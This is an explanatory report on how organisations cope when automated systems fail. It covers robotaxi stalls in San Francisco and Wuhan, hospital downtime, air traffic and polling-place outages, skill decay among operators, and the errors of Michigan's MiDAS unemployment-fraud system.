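Firefighters had a similar problem at a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 and again at 5:37, the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area, but a Waymo blocked the street and held up another fire unit. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Earlier in the afternoon, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo out of the way.

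The blackout had already made the dispatchers busier than usual, with 3,978 emergency calls that day compared with an average of 2,785. While a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo, they couldn't help anyone else, so one overloaded fallback can overload another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. That worked, but few people waiting for a blocked ambulance can get a mayor to intervene.

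Waymo could have foreseen this from an incident on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times that day, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

City agencies identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A backlog would produce this pattern, because it takes time to clear after new requests slow. But some cars were still finishing trips, and some people may have reported problems late. The city believes it undercounted because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved a stalled car, while Waymo knew of two.

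Outsiders know this much only because Waymo changed its mind. At a CPUC conference in January, its representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the total but still claimed that other stoppage data was confidential.

### Who wants what changed

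Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the March hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark lights.

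This raises the handover threshold when the wait grows, which makes sense if the cars are nearly always right. The CPUC filing doesn't give the share of checks in which a remote worker told the car not to go. If that share were one in a hundred, dropping 1,000 checks would send about ten cars into a junction when they should have waited.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and he asked what would happen in an earthquake.

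Waymo had reasons to keep operating. It wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the power company's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Train services had also been cut back, so a suspension would have left more people looking for a way home. But the stalled cars obstructed public transport too, delaying one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. By 3 p.m., when its own depots had lost power and dispatchers were starting to call the hotline, Waymo probably knew enough to stop accepting new trips.

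The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. SFMTA asked the CPUC to make companies consult local agencies on these plans, test them in discussion exercises and, if asked, on the road, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalls that he and his co-author Matthew Wansley had already called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued for regulating how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

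Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's rulemaking needed to address. But the hotline failed in June and failed the same way in December, which is a good argument against leaving the matter to the company.

### Wuhan

Smith pointed out that if the blackout had also taken down wireless networks, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help. Something close to this happened in China three months later. On 31 March 2026, cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

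凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan to a loss of communication with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop. Stopping was meant to be the safe way to wait, but some cars stopped on elevated roads, and other drivers hit several of them from behind. Police reported no injuries. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours before traffic police came. Neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back seat had brought effective help.

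FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays an account of another passenger who had less trouble getting an answer. The car's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent offered a refund and advised getting out, and the door opened normally. A fast answer was enough on an ordinary street, but a passenger on an elevated road needed someone to come in person.

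If the lost connection was the cause, more remote staff would not have helped, because they couldn't have reached the cars. In response, China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require a car to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The authorities also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and were granting them again by July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go resumed a limited service in Wuhan's outer districts in August. FintecDaily reported that, as of early September, Apollo Go had not published the cause or explained what it had fixed.

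### New rules and two more tests in San Francisco

By May 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, had adopted rules that address several of the failures during the blackout. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. After an emergency message from officials, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid an area, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and require a manual override, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

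The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will move the car. A company could meet the limit by hiring more people to answer the phone, and an ambulance could still wait just as long for a field team.

On 4 July, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymos again got stuck. The company blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars waited so long that their batteries ran out and crews had to tow them, according to 箫雨 in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*. A resident wrote that people at the scene had been told to expect three to four hours before the cars were gone. An electric car can wait in traffic only as long as its battery lasts, and many cars that start waiting together may run out at about the same time.

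Lurie afterwards wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for statewide standards. He cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The same month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

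In August, CPUC staff approved Waymo's service in more of Northern and Southern California and its use of a new type of vehicle. San Diego's transit agency had objected that the cars might block its streets and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff had asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and they found its answer responsive. But they could consider only whether the company's passenger safety plan was complete. They left road safety to the DMV and wider policy to the commission's unfinished rulemaking.

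Waymo acted sooner when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at around 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. The smaller fleet probably helped, but a company can't reduce its fleet ahead of a substation fire, which isn't forecast like a storm.

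### Ways to add capacity

An operator can prepare for a surge by keeping staff in reserve, helping the most urgent cases first, reducing the number of requests, or running a smaller service. The table applies each option to the earlier example, in which four staff receive five requests a minute for an hour. It assumes the requests come from 100 cars, each of which sends one every 100 minutes on a quiet day and every 20 minutes in a blackout.

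| Response | Wait for help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 90 minutes | Harm from the delay |
| Ten reserves join after 20 minutes | Up to 12 minutes | Ten more trained people on call |
| The most urgent tenth of requests go first | About 40 seconds on average if urgent, up to 95 minutes if not | Staff must know which requests are urgent |
| Requests return to normal after 15 minutes | Up to about 23 minutes | Some cases get no human check, or some people lose the service |
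| Only 30 of the 100 cars run | About a minute on average | 70 cars stand idle |

**Reserve staff.** Fourteen people could handle the surge with the same 17 percent chance of waiting as four people on a quiet day. Keeping all 14 on duty would be expensive, since they would be busy only a seventh of the time. People on call cost less, but they have to join quickly. If the ten reserves took an hour to join instead of 20 minutes, the longest wait would be 36 minutes instead of 12. Waymo told the CPUC that it has more than 100 specialists available around the clock for its most serious incidents, but it didn't claim they could all answer a car's request. One idea at the March hearing was to have companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already on the streets, help stalled cars.

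Instead of hiring more staff, cities can share the staff they have. If two cities each have four staff and one request a minute, combining the teams cuts the share of callers who wait from 17 percent to 6. Staff in both cities can then respond to a blackout in one. But a faulty software update may hit both at once, and if a manager has cut staff because fewer callers have to wait, the cities will be worse off than before they combined their teams.

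**Triage**, or helping the most urgent cases first, is probably the best-value option in the table. In the example, it cuts the wait for a tenth of callers from as much as 90 minutes to less than one minute, and adds at most five minutes to the longest wait for everyone else. The order should depend on how soon harm will occur. A car blocking an ambulance should come before a car with a bored passenger, even if the passenger called an hour earlier. It should also come before a case where the harm has already happened and another ten minutes will change little.

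It is hard to tell which cases are urgent. A robotaxi may not detect an ambulance four vehicles behind it, so the operator needs to hear from the ambulance crew. San Francisco had a hotline for that purpose, but callers to a priority line still wait if too few people are there to answer. Smith adds that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis in the blackout, so staff may have had to free particular cars before others could move. Waymo has since created a triage-type system, according to SFCTA. Triage can't help much when nearly every case is urgent, as when a hundred people are locked out in freezing weather.

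**Shedding load.** When many requests have the same cause, one decision can sometimes answer all of them. Waymo's message to the fleet about a power cut works this way, and so would a housing office's decision to unlock every residence hall until the card system is working again. In the example, four staff can keep up only if such a decision removes more than three in five requests. A mistake in a mass instruction affects everyone at once, so the instruction should be checked more carefully than an ordinary case. Staff have no time to spare for this during a failure, so it is better to write and test the instruction beforehand. In a failure like Wuhan's, it would already have to be stored in the cars.

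Suspending a service also reduces the load, but it moves some of the burden to people who relied on the service. In an interview about the July gridlock, Smith mentioned a janitor going home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician on the way to the hospital. Suspending a benefits program would be worse, because claimants can't get the payment from a competitor.

An operator can set the size of its service by the surge in requests it must handle. If each car asks for help every 20 minutes during a surge, four people who take two minutes per request can handle at most 40 cars, and 30 is safer because requests arrive unevenly. On a quiet day, the same four people could look after 100 cars with little waiting, so an operator that plans for quiet days will run more than three times the safer number.

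Regulators could use this calculation to tie the size of a fleet to the number of people supporting it. According to CDLLife, the DMV's new rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather when public safety requires it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That order responded to driving errors, not a shortage of staff. To set a limit based on staffing, the DMV would need to know how often cars ask for help in an emergency, how long each request takes and how many trained people are on duty, figures that Waymo has kept from the public.

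## Working by hand during an outage: hospitals, air traffic and polling places

Extra staff can help during an outage only if they know how to do the work without the computer. A manual procedure needs a recent copy of the data, forms or radios that don't depend on the failed system, trained staff, a rule for when to switch, and a way to enter the backlog once the system returns.

| | Hospital ward | Air traffic control | Polling place |
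|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the data | Patient records stored on a ward computer | Flight plans already in the control system | Printed list of voters |
| Independent tools | Paper charts, runners, a phone | Backup radios | Paper ballots and a locked box |
| Trained staff | Nurses who can chart and check doses by hand | Controllers who can work with less information | Poll workers who know which ballot to hand out |
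| When to switch | At once for urgent cases, after a set wait for others | Before the stored flight plans run out | Within minutes, because voters may leave |
| Backlog | Type in doses and results | Enter new plans and release delayed flights gradually | Record who voted and check doubtful ballots |

Deciding when to switch to paper is difficult because nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. Suppose moving a ward to paper and back takes 30 minutes of work, and the ward loses one minute of work for each minute it waits for the system. A ward that waits 30 minutes and then switches will never lose more than twice what it would have lost with perfect foresight. In a ten-minute outage it loses ten minutes, the least possible. In a five-hour outage it loses 60, when it would have lost 30 by switching immediately. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier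 who has to choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how many more days she will ski. The rule assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm, so it doesn't suit urgent work such as treating a patient in shock, when the doctor should switch to paper immediately.

### A hospital ward on paper

Hospitals call a period without their record system "downtime". A well-prepared ward has a computer on backup power that stores a copy of its patients' records and refreshes it regularly. If the last refresh was at 8:00 and the system fails at 8:55, the copy won't include the painkiller that a nurse gave at 8:50, so the next nurse has to ask about recent doses before giving another.

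To prescribe a drug, a doctor writes the order on a paper form with the patient's name, date of birth, weight and allergies. A runner takes it to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks for dangerous drug combinations that software would normally flag. The nurse compares the form with the patient's wristband, gives the drug and writes the dose on a paper chart.

Laboratory machines can often keep testing samples without the record system. Matching each result to the right patient is harder, so nurses put the same pre-printed number on the tube and the request form. The laboratory sends results back on paper. If a result is dangerously abnormal, a technician phones the ward and asks the nurse to read the number back.

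Many wards keep drugs in an automated cabinet. Normally, a nurse can take out only what a pharmacist has approved for the patient. If the cabinet loses its connection to the pharmacy, staff can switch it to an override mode that gives access to everything inside. If it loses power too, someone opens it with a key, and two people count the controlled drugs.

The override gets drugs to patients quickly, but it removes a check. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, died. The cabinet had not failed, but Vaught said overrides had become routine while the hospital was overhauling its record system. A hospital could lower this risk by keeping the most dangerous drugs out of the override or requiring a second nurse to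 check them.

When the system returns, staff have to type in what they wrote by hand. New allergies and recent doses should come first, because until someone enters a dose, the software will list it as overdue and a nurse may give it again.

Hospitals can run out of paper forms during a long outage. The US government's SAFER Guides, a set of checklists for electronic health records, have advised hospitals to keep enough forms for at least eight hours, which covers most technical faults. But hospital downtime caused by a successful cyberattack lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. A hospital could copy more forms if its printers still worked, but it would also need people to do weeks of data entry afterwards.

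### What downtime does to patients

The evidence of harm is strongest for long outages. In *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that described a problem during downtime. Nearly half concerned laboratory orders or results, and 14 percent concerned drugs. In 35 of the 76 reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or the hospital did not have one. Staff had followed a procedure successfully in only 21. Staff file these reports voluntarily, so the 76 cases don't show how often downtime hurts anyone. They would also rarely report a procedure that worked perfectly. In a later study, Larsen and colleagues found that laboratory results took 62 percent longer on average during downtime.

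Deaths are harder to attribute to an outage, partly because hospitals send new patients elsewhere, which changes the mix of people they treat. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay avoided much of this problem in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) by looking at Medicare patients who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began. They estimated that the share who died there rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Ransomware can disable almost everything for weeks, so losing only the record system for an afternoon is probably much less dangerous.

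An outage can severely disrupt care even when nobody dies. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led Britain's National Health Service to cancel almost 20,000 appointments, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. Patients may also overwhelm hospitals whose computers still work. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) found that when ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments received 35 percent more ambulances and their median waiting time rose by 48 percent.

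### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Nobody could repair them over the internet, so staff had to fix each one in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of earlier data for comparison.

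Researchers looked for disruptions at 2,232 hospitals in two ways. Every three hours, they counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded, and recorded a disruption if the count differed from its recent average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also tested the links through which outside software reads patient records. They detected disruptions at 759 of the hospitals, or 34 percent.

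The record links failed 128 times on the day of the update, compared with an average of six times a day in the previous two weeks, so chance can't explain this. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans identified, 321 recovered within six hours and 43 took more than 48 hours. (The paper describes these as counts of services, but its percentages fit only the number of hospitals.) Eight hours of paper forms would therefore have been enough for most of these hospitals, but not all.

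Tully and colleagues also tried to identify the 1,098 services that had gone down. They judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules and networked printers, which a ward may need most when working on paper.

The scans could detect that a service had stopped responding over the internet, but not whether doctors inside the hospital could still use it. All the hospitals used record software from one company, Epic, and the method works less well for services in the cloud or behind a firewall. The researchers had no data on what happened to patients. Their figures are good evidence of how many hospitals may have needed a fallback at the same time, but they don't measure how well the paper procedures worked.

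### Britain's flight plans

Air traffic controllers can work with much less information than usual if there are fewer aircraft, so their fallback usually includes keeping planes on the ground. Planes can wait there safely, but grounding them is expensive.

At 9:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the flight-planning software at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, received a flight plan it couldn't process. The route included two points outside UK airspace that had the same name but were about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software confused them while working out where the flight would leave UK airspace, and shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup was a second copy of the same software, which protects against a broken machine but not against an input the software can't handle, so it shut down on the same plan. Both systems were down within 20 seconds.

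The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this problem. By the rule of three, that record was still compatible with one failure in every 5 million plans, or about one every 20 months.

NATS had up to four hours of flight data stored, so controllers could carry on while engineers looked for the fault. According to the November 2024 final report of an independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, the engineers used up all of that time. Restarting the system didn't work. A more senior engineer was on call off site, but the system had trouble verifying the engineer's password for remote access. The next step required someone on site, and the journey took an hour and a half. Staff didn't contact Frequentis, the manufacturer, until more than four hours after the failure. The system was working again at about 2:30 p.m., less than an hour after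 Frequentis became involved.

If NATS had phoned the manufacturer after one hour, and the repair had taken as long as it did, the system would probably have been back with about two hours of stored data left. NATS needed a rule for when to call for help as well as one for when to switch to manual entry.

Staff could type in flight plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred an hour automatically. The manual procedure kept people safe but could not handle a normal day's traffic, so NATS had to limit traffic to what staff could process. More than 700,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed, and disruption continued for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

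### A battery that hid the fault

The stored flight data in Britain gave engineers time because they knew immediately that something was wrong. But a reserve can also hide a failure until it is too late to fix. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) describes an example from New York on 17 September 1991.

At 10:10 a.m. the telephone company AT&T switched one of its Manhattan buildings from street power to its own generators. A voltage spike tripped a badly adjusted relay and disconnected the equipment that converted the building's power to direct current for the phone lines on the 20th floor. Batteries kept every line working until they ran down at about 4:40 p.m., during the afternoon rush. Controllers for Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark airports then lost their radar feeds, main radios and automated links for passing flights to one another, all at once.

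Six and a half hours should have been enough time to reset a relay, but a warning bulb had burned out, a second alarm was missing a metal strap, and someone had clamped the bell so that it rang too quietly to hear. Nobody walked through the power room until the evening shift. Nobody had checked the second alarm for 15 months. It carried current only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power supply. An alarm that carries current in normal operation and sounds when the current stops would have revealed the missing strap.

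Controllers fell back on short-range radios and passed messages between towers by hand while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted traffic. Horn, citing a report from the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), puts the total at 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights. The FAA's backup phone lines for the New York area ran through the same power room as the main ones.

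Thirty-five years later, on 13 November 2026, communications failed again at several of the centres that direct planes between airports, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide (Altman and Rogoway, *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, 2026). The stop lasted about five hours and was only the second of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network linking the air traffic system had made it reboot and crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Airlines were still cancelling flights the next day, and the total ran into the thousands (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026).

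### Polling places

At many American polling places, poll workers check people in with an electronic poll book, a tablet or laptop with the list of registered voters. They use it to find a voter's name, take a signature and record that the person has voted. A printed list can replace it for a day, if it also shows who has voted early or by post. A printed list works less well in counties where people can vote at any polling place, because it can't show that someone voted across town an hour ago.

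Officials can use two kinds of ballot when equipment fails. An emergency ballot is a paper ballot for voters whose eligibility isn't in doubt, and officials count it like any other. A provisional ballot goes into an envelope with the voter's details, and officials count it only after confirming that the person was eligible and hadn't already voted. An emergency ballot is better for the voter, but a provisional ballot is safer when staff can't check the voter list.

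On 3 November 2026, the electronic poll book failed at a precinct in Washington County, Pennsylvania. The staff had a paper poll book and emergency ballots, and 23 people voted, but poll workers didn't ask them to sign the book. A court order called this a "breakdown in procedural requirements". Officials urged all 23 to come back and cast provisional ballots, and the precinct stayed open two extra hours, until 10 p.m., according to WPXI's *Court orders precinct to remain open until 10 PM* (2026). A reminder to collect signatures, printed on the cover of the paper book, might have prevented the problem.

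The remedy came the same day, which is fast for a court, but it put the burden on voters to return. Anyone who worked a late shift or missed the news might not have done so.

Other Pennsylvania counties had an easier problem that day. When ballot scanners jammed in Beaver and Butler counties, poll workers put the completed ballots in a separate compartment until someone could clear or replace the machine. The elections director said nobody in Beaver County had to leave without voting. Scanning a completed ballot hours later doesn't harm the voter, but people still in line may have to leave for work before they can vote.

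A much shorter failure drove away some voters in Broward County, Florida. The county had added a barcode check to make sure people in redrawn districts received the right ballot. When polls opened at 7 a.m., the check rejected correct ballots and blocked voters from checking in. Officials fixed it within 20 minutes. According to Schmidt (2026), in *Broward County Check-In Glitch Delays Election Day Voting*, poll workers were trained to check ballots by hand, but some voters still left. The elections supervisor didn't know how many and asked them to come back before 7 p.m. The county had used the same check without trouble in August. A rule to start checking by hand after the first few rejections might have kept the line moving.

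A slow backup can be almost as bad as none. In Apache County, Arizona, which includes part of the Navajo Nation, the ballot printers stopped working with the poll books less than half an hour after polls opened in 2024. Some polling places had lines of two to three hours, according to Votebeat's *An Arizona county was unprepared for Election Day* (2026). The county maintained that people could still vote by backup methods. That may have been true, but the long lines are strong evidence that those methods couldn't handle the number of voters.

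### The Microsoft outage

Most offices have no printed list to fall back on, but they do have telephones, and in November 2026 many had to find out how much they could do by phone. Microsoft's email, cloud and AI services began to fail around midday on Thursday 12 November and were still failing on Friday morning, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026). The outage affected companies, governments, courts and hospital systems (ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026) and cut off communications at several schools (Education Week's *Microsoft Outage Shows Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider*, 2026).

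Some organisations kept working when Microsoft services failed. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, reports that businesses phoned their customers and partners. The Greek article *Μια βλάβη στη Microsoft γύρισε τον πλανήτη δεκαετίες πίσω* (The Paper, 2026) describes a return to faxes, landlines and handwritten prescriptions during nearly 24 hours without Outlook and Teams. It also mentions employees celebrating an unexpected day off, so not every employer had a fallback.

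These are anecdotes, and an office that turned to a fax machine is more likely to be written about than one where everyone waited. They do suggest that a phone call is a good substitute for urgent messages between people who already know each other, though it is a poor one for a shared calendar or an archive of old emails. A company that makes its calls through Teams would have lost its phones too, and staff can't ring a customer whose number is stored only in Outlook.

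Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that chlorine injured fifteen guests at a German theme park hotel after the outage blocked the warnings. As in New York in 1991, people could not respond because the alarm never reached them. A siren wired directly to a gas sensor can sound without relying on email.

### Skills that fade

People may have the right forms and a working phone and still be out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then spends most of the day watching a machine, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. By then the operator's skills have weakened, and the operator knows less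 about what the process has been doing than someone who has been running it by hand.

Bainbridge noticed that the automation of her time relied on people who had learned to do the work manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to practise. Gaube and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, arguing that a person can take over safely only if they know enough about the current situation.

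Experiments with pilots support part of her argument. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. With only 16 pilots, the study was too small to show how common such problems are, and the pilots in the simulator were never in real danger.

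Arthur and colleagues (1998) found the same pattern for many other skills in a review of 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of a trained group to about the bottom 8 percent. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. This is a problem for fallback, because a nurse checking a drug dose without software relies more on mental skills.

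Doctors may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

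The drop is worrying, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so other changes could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found unaided before, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study ended too soon to tell whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

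### Whether drills help

Practice preserves some emergency skills if it is frequent enough. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a mannequin every month, or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 percent of those who had practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of the three-month group and 15 percent of the yearly group. Resuscitating a mannequin is much simpler than running a ward without computers, so the same timetable might not work for outage drills, but the result suggests that one drill a year is very little practice.

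Staff can also learn to handle a drill without learning to handle a real failure. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots on emergencies such as an engine failure or an aerodynamic stall. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but their responses were slower and varied more when the same problems came unexpectedly. A hospital that announces its drill a week ahead and tells everyone which system will fail is probably testing the easier case.

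There is little direct evidence on downtime drills. Larsen's safety reports include many cases in which staff didn't follow the procedure, and practice might have helped them, but the reports can't show how many had ever practised it. Hospitals could learn more when they take their record systems offline for regular maintenance. They usually do this at night, which is safer because the fewest patients need care then, but it means night staff get most of the practice. A hospital could also have one daytime ward at a time chart on paper for an hour, with the computer still running as a backup, and then count the errors when staff type the charts back in.

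## Undoing wrong decisions about money, benefits and votes

A wrong decision about a benefit can do damage for years, even while the computers run normally, because other people and offices act on it. The tax office keeps a refund, an employer deducts money from wages, and the rent goes unpaid. Changing the decision is only part of putting this right.

### The steps of a remedy

Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly flags a woman as having worked while she claimed. Her payment of $300 a week is stopped, and she is ordered to repay $2,000. The agency first has to restore the payment and suspend the debt until it has decided the case. This interim relief has to come before the review because her rent may fall due during the review. A person then reviews the case, with the power to reach a different decision and the time to ask her for facts that aren't in the file.

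If the reviewer decides in the claimant's favour, staff have to enter the new decision in every system that holds the old one. If five systems hold the old decision and staff correct each one with 95 percent reliability, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so nearly one in four successful claimants would still have a wrong record somewhere.

Next, the agency pays the missed weeks and refunds anything it collected under the old decision. It also compensates her for losses that a refund doesn't cover, such as overdraft fees. Finally, it corrects the cause of the error and looks for other people it affected, since many won't know they have grounds to complain. The White House text calls for most of these steps, but its test of effectiveness omits compensation.

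### How MiDAS decided who had committed fraud

Michigan's use of MiDAS, a program for accusing unemployment claimants of fraud, shows what happens without these steps. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using it on 1 October 2013. The most detailed account is *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit brought by five claimants. A contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

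MiDAS compared each claimant's benefits with the wages that employers reported every quarter. If an employer didn't give a weekly breakdown, the program divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would record earnings of $500 in every week, and he would appear to have worked throughout his claim. The file of Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, showed wages of exactly $733.45 a week for 13 weeks in a row.

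The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information and, in a multiple-choice question, why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Under the program's rules, she had committed fraud if she chose "I needed the money", even if she had answered no to the first question. She had also committed fraud under the rules if she failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

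Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails told them to log in but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the program kept sending more to the same address.

A claimant found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty, which was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. Interest ran at 1 percent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a payment demand. If the claimant still did not pay, the system had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

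Staff took part in some of these decisions by opening a case or issuing the finding, but they used the same decision rules as the program. This makes it hard to count the fully automatic cases. The agency once estimated that such cases made up only 14.8 percent of its fraud findings, but its later review classed nearly two-thirds of the cases it covered as resolved by computer.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

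The widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an early, partial review. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports.

The full review gave a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. The state withdrew about 70 percent of these accusations. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings it attributed to the computer alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. If all the cases in the first review were computer-only, the state reversed about 74 percent of the remaining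 computer-only findings, which would mean the early sample was not typical.

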